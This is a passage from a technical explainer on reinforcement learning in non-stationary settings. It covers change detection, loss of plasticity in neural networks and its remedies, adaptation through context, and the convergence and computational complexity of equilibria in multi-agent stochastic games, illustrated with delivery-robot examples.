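A second test used a simulated road junction. MORPHIN detected an increase in traffic at episode 3,000 and recovered quickly, though it also received new, more aggressive signal settings at that point. It did not detect a decrease in traffic at episode 8,000, because the new rewards fell within the range of earlier ones. Its performance still improved, since lighter traffic is easier to manage, but because it missed the change, it did not search for a policy better suited to the new conditions.

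A run without any change is a necessary control because it shows false alarms and how much exploration lowers performance when the rules are stable. An agent that starts from nothing at the moment of the change is another useful control. If it learns the new rules faster than the experienced agent, the old knowledge is slowing learning, and a full restart would be better.

The timing of the changes should vary as well. If the environment changes exactly every 1,000 episodes, a scheduled restart may do well only because its schedule happens to match. Gerogiannis and colleagues avoided this by drawing the lengths of the stable periods at random. Each run should also include many changes, because an agent that uses a neural network may recover quickly from the first change but much more slowly from the twentieth, as the network loses its plasticity.

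## Keeping neural networks able to adapt

In the two-route example, the robot stored a separate number for each route. Updating one number didn't change the other, and the thousandth update was as easy as the first. Updating a neural network can erase knowledge that is still correct, and over many updates the network can gradually lose its plasticity, the ability to keep learning new things. A well-chosen step size doesn't prevent either problem. Restarting from scratch restores plasticity but discards everything the agent knows.

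### Forgetting what is still true

Suppose a tiny network estimates the value of the High Street as $u$ and the value of Mill Lane as $u + v$. It has correctly learned $u = 10$ and $v = -6$, which makes Mill Lane worth 4. Roadworks then reduce the value of the High Street to 1. As the robot drives along the High Street, training lowers $u$ to 1, and the estimate for Mill Lane falls to −5, even though Mill Lane hasn't changed and the robot hasn't been there. A designer can't simply remove shared weights like $u$, because they also let a network apply what it learns on one street to others.

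When an agent learning new tasks loses much of its ability to do earlier ones, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. They measure it by training an agent on a series of tasks and, after each one, retesting it on all the earlier ones. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three families of remedies. Replay mixes old experience into new training, regularisation limits changes that would conflict with earlier tasks, and parameter isolation uses different network weights for different tasks.

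All three protect old knowledge, which helps only if that knowledge is still correct or will become correct again. A robot should remember through the summer how to drive on ice. But if it keeps replaying safe crossings from before the lorries came, it will learn that crossing is still safe.

### How a network loses plasticity

Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, define plasticity as the share of avoidable error that a network can remove with a fixed amount of training, averaged over the tasks it might face. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the network's error and the lowest error it could achieve, the share for one task is

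$$1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{after}}}{\Delta_{\text{before}}}$$

A network that reduces this gap from 0.5 to 0.1 in 1,000 updates scores 0.8. If a year later it reduces the gap only from 0.5 to 0.4 on an equally hard task, it scores 0.2.

A network can become less able to adapt when some of its units become inactive. Networks consist of layers of simple units. A common type, the ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. If the total becomes negative for every input, the unit always outputs 0. Small changes to its weights then have no effect, so training doesn't change them, even when the unit would be useful for a new task. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) count a unit as dormant if its average output is less than a tenth of its layer's average. They also count units whose total is positive for more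 than 90 per cent of inputs. A ReLU whose total is always positive outputs that total unchanged, so it adds nothing to the range of curves and boundaries the network can represent.

Active units can also become copies of one another. If 512 units all rise and fall together, the next layer receives only one signal. Researchers track this with the stable rank, roughly the number of independent patterns that account for 99 per cent of a layer's output.

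Weights also tend to grow during training. In networks that normalise their signals, only the direction of a unit's weights matters. A sideways step of 0.1 turns a weight vector of length 1 by about 6 degrees, but one of length 10 by only 0.6 degrees. The average size of the weights is easy to monitor.

The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, can also become tuned to old data. A popular one, Adam, keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Suppose a weight's gradient has settled at 0.01 and jumps to 1 when the task changes. With the usual settings, the average of the squares catches up more slowly than the average gradient, so within about a dozen updates the weight's updates are more than six times their normal size. This burst of large updates can leave units permanently inactive.

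Reinforcement learning adds another problem when an agent stores all its experience and learns from random samples of it. After 1,000 episodes, the newest one makes up only a thousandth of the store. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* that the learning signal from new data shrinks in the same proportion, leaving aside changes in the agent's own value estimates. A plain average adapts slowly for the same reason, and this would hold back even an undamaged network. Sampling recent experience more often, as they propose, improved several standard algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games.

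### From image pairs to a walking robot

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that agents lose the ability to learn good policies as they cycle through Atari games. The most systematic evidence came from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), in which networks trained on a long series of equally difficult tasks. In each task, the network learned from 1,200 images to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, and was then tested on 200 new images. Since the tasks didn't get harder, a falling score meant that the network was learning less well.

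The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network (one with no hidden layers), and some did worse. An earlier version of the study, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a drop from 89 to 77 per cent.

In a second test, the network learned 100 classes of images, five at a time, and kept training on the old ones, which largely ruled out forgetting. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training improved accuracy at first but reduced it after 40 classes, and by the end the original network's accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the new one's.

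The reinforcement learning test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", rewarded for moving forward efficiently. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The policy-gradient method PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when friction never changed, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had gone dormant. As an agent learns, its policy changes, and so does the data it collects, even in a world with fixed rules.

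Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which adds a few steps to normal training:

1. After each update, score every unit by a running average of the size of its output, multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. At a very low rate, pick the lowest-scoring unit that has passed a minimum age. In the image-class test, a layer of 512 units lost about one unit every 200 updates.
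3. Give that unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that at first it has no effect on the network's output.
4. Protect it until it reaches the minimum age, because its score starts at zero.

This eliminated the loss in the image-class test. On the ant, the results depended heavily on the exact settings unless the method was combined with a small penalty on large weights. With both, the robot adapted to each new friction with little or no decline. The penalty alone also helped, but when friction was constant, it kept the weights too small for the ant to settle on good behaviour.

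### Is sudden change to blame?

In most plasticity experiments, the task changes suddenly to an unrelated one. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether these sudden switches cause the loss of plasticity. Their networks had to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, and each new task assigned new labels. With sudden switches, accuracy on the training images fell from 100 per cent to chance level after 50 tasks. When the labels instead faded from old to new in steps of 2 per cent, accuracy stayed almost perfect. Larger steps gave results in between.

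They explain this by picturing the network's error as a landscape in which training moves downhill. If the landscape shifts slightly, the network stays in the same valley and can follow the lowest point as it moves. A sudden change may leave it in a different, worse valley. They prove that training can follow the valley under certain conditions, including that each small change stretches or rotates the landscape only slightly.

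These were all supervised tasks, in which a network's answers don't affect the data it sees next. This matters because when the ant collapsed on a floor with constant friction, most of the units went dormant without any task switch, sudden or gradual. Sudden switches therefore can't explain all the loss in reinforcement learning, though they may make it much worse.

Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) studied gradual change in reinforcement learning in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*. They slowly varied the body mass of simulated walking robots, and in a navigation task they varied how often the agent's action was replaced by another. In some agents, they reset part of the network to restore plasticity, either by continual backpropagation or by replacing the last layer once, halfway through training. Other agents used methods that protect old knowledge,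 and these methods did better. Chua and colleagues conclude that the main problem under gradual change is instability, in which new learning disrupts what the agent already knows.

Their best agent learned successor features, which separate the expected results of an action from the rewards for those results. Suppose the robot's predictions for an action are 0.9 deliveries and 0.02 collisions, after discounting. With rewards of 10 and −50, the action's value is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 50 = 8$. The agent kept several copies of the weights behind these predictions. The fastest copy learned from new experience, each of the others changed more slowly than the one before it, and neighbouring copies pulled each other's weights closer. New experience could therefore change behaviour quickly without erasing what the slower copies had stored.

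The conclusion is less well supported than the performance results. Chua and colleagues note that they didn't measure plasticity directly, so a reset may fail to help either because the network was still plastic or because the reset destroyed more than it restored. Much of the drift also returned to earlier conditions, which favours agents that remember. Still, the study does show that adding plasticity can be the wrong remedy.

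### Restoring plasticity without causing a collapse

Two newer remedies avoid complete resets. Rosseau and colleagues try to stop each layer from stretching or shrinking the signals that pass through it. If each of ten layers halves a signal, about a thousandth of it remains at the end. If each multiplies it by 1.5, it grows 58-fold. A layer's singular values, written $\sigma_i$, measure how much it stretches signals in different directions, so the method adds the penalty

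$$\sum_i (\sigma_i^2 - 1)^2$$

which is zero when every direction keeps its length. The penalty acts on the weights directly, so it can move an inactive unit that normal training can't reach. It also makes the units' weights point in different directions. Their optimiser, AdamO, applies the penalty separately from Adam's running averages.

AdamO was tested with PPO on miniature versions of four Atari games. The agent cycled through the games 20 times, with 15 million steps per game each time, or 1.2 billion steps in all. Each switch also shuffled the parts of the input image. Over eight runs, ordinary PPO lost its ability to learn, while AdamO maintained its performance through all 20 cycles and matched or beat the other remedies. Dohare and colleagues had concluded that sustained learning needs a random component as well as gradients. AdamO adds no random resets, so its success is evidence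 against that conclusion, at least for these games.

McCutcheon and colleagues reset units only partially, at regular intervals. In the default setting, each reset moves a unit's weights at most 1.5 per cent of the way towards fresh random values. Units of average or below-average usefulness get the full adjustment. A unit 10 per cent above average gets about a third of it, and one 50 per cent above average gets almost none.

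They trained a version of the ant for 400 million steps and changed the friction every 20 million. In 15 runs, theirs was the only method that never collapsed, which they defined as a large drop in return lasting at least 4 million steps. When they counted smaller drops too, every method that fully reset units collapsed in more than 40 per cent of runs, including continual backpropagation, which had kept the ant walking in the original, much shorter experiment. Partial resets also had the best final score on a series of miniature Atari games, 52 against 15 for the next best method, although there were only five runs and the scores varied widely.

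These collapses suggest that both sides of the dispute are partly right. The agent without any remedy also collapsed, as its dormant units multiplied, but replacing whole units was disruptive enough to cause failures itself.

### What would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would measure plasticity separately from performance. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measured plasticity at intervals during training. They added random offsets to the network's current outputs, used the results as targets, and measured how much of the error the network could remove in a set number of updates. They tested agents learning to control simulated bodies with noisy sensors and actions, in environments whose rules did not change. Plasticity fell most early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, however, agents failed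 mainly because their value estimates grew out of control.

Nobody has yet combined a plasticity test with controlled changes in the environment. Researchers could change a floor's friction by the same total amount in one jump, ten steps or a thousand, and use a floor that never changes for comparison. If sudden switches cause most of the damage, networks trained on slowly changing floors should keep passing the plasticity test. If instability is the main problem, performance should fall even though the networks still pass.

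The experiment would also need to distinguish between two causes of failure, a damaged network and poor data. An ant that keeps falling over collects little useful experience about walking. Training a new network on the old agent's data would show whether the data alone explains the failure. The actions should have the same amount of random variation in every condition, because Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that this amount significantly affects how much plasticity PPO loses. Some changes should return the environment to an earlier state and others should not, to show when protecting old knowledge is worthwhile.

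### Adapting through memory

A network whose weights never change can't lose plasticity or overwrite its skills. It can still adapt if its recent experience is part of its input, which researchers call its context. The policy then has the form

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid o, C)$$

where $o$ is the current observation, $C$ is the context and $\theta$ are the fixed weights. A new result changes $C$, and so can change the next action.

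Training on many different tasks produces this ability. In one method, a reinforcement learning agent attempts each task many times and keeps its memory between attempts. No single behaviour works on every task, so the agent does best by learning to identify its current task. In algorithm distillation, a model is instead trained on records of other agents learning, from their first attempts to competent behaviour. It learns to predict each action from everything before it, and as its own record grows, its behaviour improves as theirs did.

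Suppose the robot trains in simulations of the two equally common kinds of town from the earlier example, the safe kind and the kind where 15 per cent of crossings on green end in a collision. Without memory, it could do no better than take the footbridge, which earns 5.9 per trip. With memory, it can learn to cross until its first collision and take the footbridge from then on. In a safe town, it then earns 10 per trip. In a dangerous one, it crosses about seven times on average and earns about 33 less in total than if it had always taken the footbridge. Over 100 trips with a green light, it averages about 7.8 per trip across both kinds of town.

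After a single collision, the robot permanently stops crossing, even though its weights don't change. It can react this fast because it was trained on only two kinds of town. In a third kind, where 2 per cent of crossings end in a collision, crossing is worth 8.8, but the robot would still give it up after its first collision.

### When the context is out of date

Now suppose the council bans lorries from a dangerous town. The robot's context still contains the old collision, so it keeps taking the footbridge, loses 4.1 per trip, and stops collecting the evidence that would correct its choice. Run and Ding call such context stale and argue that an agent in a changing world has to judge which parts of its experience still apply.

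Deleting old experience is a crude solution. If the context holds only the last 50 trips, the robot will try the crossing again once the collision drops out of the context. But if the town is still dangerous, it will have a new collision about every 57 trips. Old experience can also become useful again, for example when winter returns. Some agents instead search a large memory for relevant episodes, but searching by similarity or score may return episodes from before a change.

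A better approach is to include changes in training, so that the agent learns how long evidence stays reliable and when to check again. This works only if those changes resemble the real ones. Run and Ding point out that many current tests measure only how well agents handle new tasks or improve with more context. Those results are weak evidence that an agent will recover when the rules change partway through. They recommend measuring recovery after a change and deliberately giving the agent outdated context.

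| | Continued training | Fixed weights with context |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually needs many updates | Can change after one observation |
| Reach | Can learn things that the original training left out, if the network stays plastic | Covers only changes like those in training, and only what fits in the context |
| Risk | Forgetting, lost plasticity, collapse | Stale context, and confident mistakes in unfamiliar conditions |
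| Undoing a mistake | Needs a saved copy of the weights | Clearing the context may be enough |

A designer can use both. The robot could use its context to adapt to daily changes in traffic, and the company could retrain the network when a new kind of danger appears.

### When the best agents never stop learning

Whether an agent with fixed weights is still learning depends on how learning is defined. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) start from a set of basic policies, called the basis. They show that any agent can be described as switching between the members of some basis as its experience grows. An agent has stopped learning, relative to that basis, if it settles on one member forever. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

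In one example, an agent moves around a grid whose walls and rewards follow one of ten patterns. The pattern has a one-in-1,000 chance of changing on each step, and the agent can't see which one is active. Each pattern has a different best policy, so an agent that settles on one policy will have the wrong one after the next switch. As expected, Q-learning with a constant step size earned more than a version whose step size shrank to zero.

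The choice of basis can lead to odd results. If the basis contains only "always cross", "always wait" and "always take the footbridge", a robot that obeys the traffic light keeps switching between policies and counts as a continual learner. The same robot counts as having settled on one policy if the basis includes policies that depend on the colour of the light. Abel and colleagues reply that the choice isn't arbitrary in practice, because limits on memory and computing determine which policies a designer can build. A natural basis for a neural network is the set of all its possible weights.

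By that standard, a robot that adapts only through its context stopped learning when its training ended. This isn't necessarily a disadvantage on the grid with ten patterns, where one fixed set of weights could learn to recognise each pattern from recent experience and respond correctly. But if new patterns keep appearing, or if the world is too big for one fixed set of weights, as the big world hypothesis suggests, the weights have to keep changing and the network has to stay plastic.

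## What fails when other agents are learning too

An agent may never settle on good behaviour if the agents around it are also learning, even when its step size is suitable and its network is fully plastic.

### Stochastic games and their equilibria

Researchers model such problems as stochastic games, also called Markov games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A stochastic game has states and a discount factor, like a Markov decision process, but several agents act at every step and each has its own reward. With $n$ agents, the probability of the next state is $p(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, and agent $i$'s reward is $r_i(s, a_1, \ldots, a_n)$. These functions do not change over time. With one agent, the game is an ordinary Markov decision process.

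The simplest games have only one state. Suppose two delivery robots from rival companies meet on a narrow bridge every day, and each can slow down or rush. The table lists the first robot's reward and then the second's. The numbers come from the game of chicken in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026).

| | Second robot slows | Second robot rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First robot slows | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
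| First robot rushes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each robot's best policy depends on what the other does, because rushing is better if the other slows and slowing is better if the other rushes. Game theorists therefore look for equilibria.

In a **Nash equilibrium**, the agents choose independently, and none of them can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. The bridge example has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one robot always rushes and the other always slows. In the third, each robot slows with probability two thirds, and both earn about 4.7 on average. The first robot's reward is 7, 2 or about 4.7, depending on the equilibrium, so a designer who knows only that training reached an equilibrium knows little about how well the robot is doing.

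A **coarse correlated equilibrium** also allows a shared signal to link the agents' choices. Suppose a signal at the bridge picks at random among three outcomes: both robots slow, only the first slows, or only the second slows. Each robot sees only its own instruction. If both follow the signal, each earns 5 on average. A robot that always rushed would meet a slowing robot two times in three and earn 4.7 on average. Always slowing would also earn 4.7, so neither robot gains by ignoring the signal.

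Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, state the condition formally. A joint policy $\pi$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium with error $\varepsilon$ if, for every agent $i$,

$$\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $V_i(\pi)$ is agent $i$'s expected return when everyone follows $\pi$. The first term is the highest return it could expect from following a policy of its own while the others keep following $\pi$. A Nash equilibrium must meet the same condition, and the agents' choices must also be independent.

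The word "coarse" means that an agent must decide whether to obey before it sees its instruction, which makes the condition quite weak. For example, suppose a signal in rock-paper-scissors assigns both players the same random move each round. Every round is a draw, and a player who ignores the signal and always plays rock still breaks even on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who looked at the instruction first could win every round.

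### The problem that each agent faces

If all the other agents keep their policies fixed, agent $i$ is back in a Markov decision process. Its transition probabilities and rewards are averages over what the others do:

$$p_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; p(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

$$\bar r_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, and $\pi_{-i}$ gives their probabilities. This is called the induced decision process.

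At the bridge, if the second robot slows with probability $q$, the first robot earns $2 + 4q$ on average by slowing and $7q$ by rushing. At $q = 0.5$, slowing is better, by 4 to 3.5. If the second robot learns to slow 80 per cent of the time, rushing is better, by 5.6 to 5.2. The first robot's best action has changed, although the table of rewards is the same.

Q-learning can still work when another agent reacts to the learner by a fixed rule. Suppose the second robot always copies what the first one did the day before. The first robot can treat its own last action as the state, and the rules are then fixed. With a discount factor of 0.9, slowing every day is worth 60, while rushing once and then slowing every day is worth 57.4. Q-learning can learn this in the usual way. It loses its guarantee when the second robot changes its rule as it learns, because the action values Q-learning is estimating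 then keep changing.

The averages can also mislead agents that want the same thing. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents receive the same reward, which depends on both their choices:

| | B picks 1 | B picks 2 | B picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks 1 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| A picks 2 | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| A picks 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Early in training, while B is still choosing at random, option 1 earns A an average of −3.3, option 2 earns −4.7 and option 3 earns 1.3. A therefore learns to pick option 3, and B does too, for the same reason. They end up with 4 instead of 10, and neither can do better by changing only its own choice. A single controller choosing for both would find the pair of choices that earns 10 at once.

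### Change that responds to the agent

Rain also changes a robot's rewards, but the robot's behavior doesn't affect the rain. A designer can therefore use last month's weather records to estimate what another policy would have earned. Records of other learners don't allow this. If the first robot had rushed every day last month, the second might have learned to slow down, so a record in which the second robot mostly rushed doesn't show what would have happened. D'Andrea and Light (2026) point out in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the history of play doesn't determine what a different policy would have earned unless someone also specifies how the other learners would have reacted.

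This undermines regret as a measure of performance, including dynamic regret, since both compare the agent with policies it did not follow.

Faster tracking may not help either. Suppose each robot always chooses the best response to what the other did the day before. If both slowed yesterday, both rush today and earn 0, then both slow tomorrow and earn 6, and the cycle repeats. Each averages 3, less than the 4.7 each would earn by slowing at random two times in three. Each robot's adaptation makes the other's out of date, whereas an agent that adapted this quickly to the weather would lose only on the days when the weather changed.

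Stored experience becomes outdated for the same reason. The lorries made the robot's old records of safe crossings misleading only once, but when the drivers learn too, each change in the robot's policy can make its records obsolete again.

Some methods reweight old experience to correct for changes in the agent's own policy, which is possible because the agent knows how likely it was to take each action then and how likely it is now. As Garrido-Merchán notes, when other agents are learning too, it would also have to correct for changes in their policies, and it usually doesn't know their action probabilities unless the designer gives it access to them during training.

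How fast knowledge expires depends on how fast the others learn. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, considers patterns that most of an agent's successful episodes share, such as "wait for the bus to pass, then cross". He derives a minimum time for which such a pattern stays reliable, assuming that the agent's own policy stays fixed and the others change theirs only between episodes. The guarantee lasts for about

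$$\frac{m\,p_0}{k\,d}$$

episodes. In this formula, $p_0$ is the agent's success rate at the start, $k$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $d$ is the most that one update can change the others' action probabilities. The margin $m$ is the difference between the share of successes that contain the pattern now and the smallest share the designer would accept.

Suppose the pattern appears in 95 per cent of successes and the designer would accept as little as 80 per cent, so $m$ is 0.15. If the robot succeeds half the time, an episode has 20 steps and each update moves the others' probabilities by at most 0.0001, the guarantee lasts about 37 episodes. If the others learn ten times as fast, it lasts about four. It also lasts about four if the others learn at the original rate but the robot succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, because a small change across all its episodes can then be a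 large change among the few successful ones.

### Two learners who never settle

In the game of matching pennies, two sensible learners drive each other away from the equilibrium. Each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability one half, and each earns 0 on average.

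Write the first player's probability of heads as $\tfrac12 + x$ and the second's as $\tfrac12 + y$. The first player's expected reward is then $4xy$, and the second's is $-4xy$. Suppose both are gradient learners, so at each step they move their own probabilities in the direction that raises their own expected reward. With a step size of $\alpha$, they make these two updates simultaneously:

$$x \leftarrow x + 4\alpha y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 4\alpha x$$

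After one step, the squared distance from the equilibrium is

$$(x + 4\alpha y)^2 + (y - 4\alpha x)^2 = (1 + 16\alpha^2)\,(x^2 + y^2)$$

With a step size of 0.05, the squared distance grows by 4 per cent per step, so players who start at a distance of 0.1 are 0.5 away after about 82 steps. The table shows a pair who start with $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0$.

| Step | First player's chance of heads | Second player's chance of heads | Distance |
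|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 32 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 82 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The first player favours heads, so the second shifts towards tails to avoid a match. The first then shifts towards tails too, and the second moves back towards heads. After about 32 steps, they have completed one cycle and are almost twice as far from the equilibrium as when they started. At step 86, the second player's probability of heads reaches 1, and from then on the players keep circling near the edge of the possible range.

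These learners know their gradients exactly, so noise doesn't cause the spiral. A smaller step size only slows it. Shrinking the step size over time, as the proof for Q-learning requires, makes the total growth in the distance from the equilibrium finite, but that distance never falls, so the players end up circling the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance.

The usual summary statistics don't show this cycling. Over the first 82 steps, the players' average probabilities of heads are 0.49 and 0.47, and the first player's average reward is about 0.01, all close to their equilibrium values. But if the first player stopped learning at step 82, an opponent who knew its policy could win 0.89 per round. Garrido-Merchán reports a similar run in which a measure of the distance from equilibrium rose from 0.036 to 1.202 over 2,000 steps while the return stayed at zero. He warns that a flat learning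 curve in such a game may indicate cycling rather than convergence.

A Q-learner that always picks the action with the highest value also can't represent the equilibrium, because it can't choose heads with probability one half.

### A limit on learning rules

Better learning rules converge in matching pennies, but Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no rule in a large class converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. These rules are uncoupled, meaning that how a player adjusts its strategy doesn't depend on the other players' reward functions. The player may still know its own reward function and the others' current strategies, which is more than an agent knows if it learns only from its own rewards.

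One proof uses a game with three players in a circle, each choosing between two options. Each player wants to choose differently from the next. In the only equilibrium, all three choose at random, picking each option with probability one half.

Suppose players 2 and 3 are at one half, but player 1 is at 0.51. In a slightly different game, where one of player 3's rewards is about 1.04 instead of 1, this position is the equilibrium. A rule that always leads to the equilibrium must keep player 1 still in that game. But player 1's rule can't depend on player 3's rewards, so player 1 must stay still in the original game too. The same argument applies to the other players, so none directly corrects its own small errors.

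This rules out stable convergence. If the learners reliably returned to the equilibrium, a small cloud of starting points around it would shrink in volume. How fast it shrinks depends only on how strongly each player corrects its own error. Here none of the three players corrects its own error at all, so some starting points must move away.

The theorem applies to rules under which strategies change smoothly in continuous time, without randomness, and in a way that depends only on current strategies, not on earlier play. It also requires the rule to work in every game close to the original one. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can reach Nash equilibria in special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, where each player can infer the other's rewards from their own. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in general. Hart and Mas-Colell write that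 "there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium concept or in the dynamic".

Real learning agents often have memory and act partly at random, so the theorem doesn't cover all of them. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, a later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. These methods search for an equilibrium, and the guarantee that they eventually find one doesn't make them practical for large games. Garrido-Merchán adds that no uncoupled rule with finite memory makes the players' action probabilities converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

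### Equilibria that are hard to compute

If Nash equilibrium is too demanding a target, coarse correlated equilibrium is an obvious alternative. In a one-state game, linear programming can find one quickly. Learners can also approach one without coordinating, since the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium if each player's regret per round shrinks to zero.

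With several states, the difficulty depends on the form of the joint policy. The most convenient form is a stationary policy, which gives the same probabilities every time the agents visit a state. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows an algorithm that solves all of them in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Computing a Nash equilibrium is one of the hardest problems in the class. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would make it possible to solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

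The result holds for two players who take turns, with a fixed discount factor and a fixed margin of error. It holds unconditionally if the condition is that neither player can gain much by deviating, whatever the starting state. If the condition only has to hold on average over the starting states, the result depends on an unproved conjecture called "PCP for PPAD".

Hardness is easier to prove when players take turns. If only one player acts in each state, a shared signal has no choices to link, so a coarse correlated equilibrium is no easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-hard in games where both players affect the rewards but only one affects the next state, even with two actions per player. A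 shared signal can matter in these games, so turn-taking is not the only source of the difficulty.

These results concern the worst case and depend on the policy being stationary. If the joint policy may also depend on the number of steps so far, a computer that knows the game can work backwards from the last step, solving a one-state game at each point. Daskalakis and colleagues also give a method for learning such a policy in an unknown game. The number of episodes it needs grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but the agents must share random numbers. Robots from the same company could do this easily, but robots from rival companies could do it only if the companies first agreed to cooperate.

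### The price of learning independently

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, ask what agents can achieve without communicating, sharing random numbers or seeing each other's policies. However, the agents all use the same learning algorithm, and the main result assumes unusually good feedback. After every episode, each agent learns the exact value of each of its actions in every state, given the others' current policies.

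Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, the record of the agents' policies approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, with an error of the order of

$$T^{-3/(3H+1)}$$

The number of episodes needed rises steeply with the horizon $H$, the number of steps in each episode. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 2,000 episodes when $H = 3$ and about 20 billion when $H = 10$.

The algorithm keeps each agent's problem stable by making behavior at early steps of an episode change more slowly than behavior at later steps. An agent's early actions affect which states all the agents reach later, so early behavior has to change slowly enough for learning at the later steps to keep up. For an error of 0.1 and an episode of three steps, the learning rates from first step to last are roughly 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, apart from a common factor. Each extra step in the episode adds another learning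 rate ten times smaller.

For two players with two actions each and three-step episodes, the formula with its constants included guarantees an error of 0.1 only after nearly 20 trillion episodes, even with the most favourable setting. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee on a typical problem, as with the regret bounds for a single agent.

More realistic agents see only the states they visit, their own actions and their own costs. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove a similar result for them if the agents also hold their policies fixed for blocks of episodes while they estimate the action values, and if every state has some minimum chance of being visited as long as all the agents keep exploring a little. The second condition could fail for a street that the robot can reach only if several other robots all make way.

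Discounting helps because it makes distant rewards matter less, so the agents can ignore everything after a certain number of steps. The time they need then grows faster than any fixed power of the required precision, but more slowly than an exponential. Yorulmaz and colleagues also argue that no algorithm that outputs a list of policies of manageable length can reduce this growth to a fixed power. Their argument relies on "ETH for PPAD", a conjecture that PPAD problems take almost exponential time. This assumption has been less secure since OpenAI's October 2026 proof refuted similar hypotheses about logic problems. Every PPAD problem can be rewritten as a logic problem, so a fast enough method for logic problems would refute this conjecture too.

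### What ordinary learners do achieve

D'Andrea and Light ask what kind of equilibrium the algorithms already in use reach. Their answer is a weaker concept, Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium, which describes a collection of joint policies, such as those that a group of learners passes through during training. Suppose one policy from the collection is in force, but an agent sees only the current state, not which policy is in force. The agent may replace its action in this state with a fixed one, after which everyone returns to the policy in force. The collection is an equilibrium if no agent can gain on average from such a replacement.

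In one of their examples, learners can meet this condition without being at a Nash equilibrium. Two players share a facility that is either working or broken. When it works, it earns each player 1 per step. When it is broken, each can pay 0.5 towards a repair, and each payment adds one third to the chance that it works on the next step. The discount factor is 0.8. Nobody pays while the facility works, because payments then have no effect. When it is broken, a player should pay if the other pays less than half the time. So in a Nash equilibrium, either one player always pays and the other never does, or both pay half the time.

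Suppose play is divided equally between two policies. In one, the first player pays two thirds of the time and the second never pays. In the other, the roles are reversed. Neither policy is a Nash equilibrium. By always paying for the repair, the first player would gain about 0.04 under the first policy and lose about 0.04 under the second. It can't tell which policy is in force, so the gain and the loss cancel out. Never paying would be worse. Two learners could alternate between these policies forever and still meet D'Andrea and Light's condition.

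They prove that two standard types of algorithm approach this kind of equilibrium in any discounted game with finitely many states and actions:

- An actor-critic method learns continuously during a single run. Each agent sees the state, everyone's actions and its own reward. The agents explore less and less over time, and random actions must be able to lead from any state to any other.
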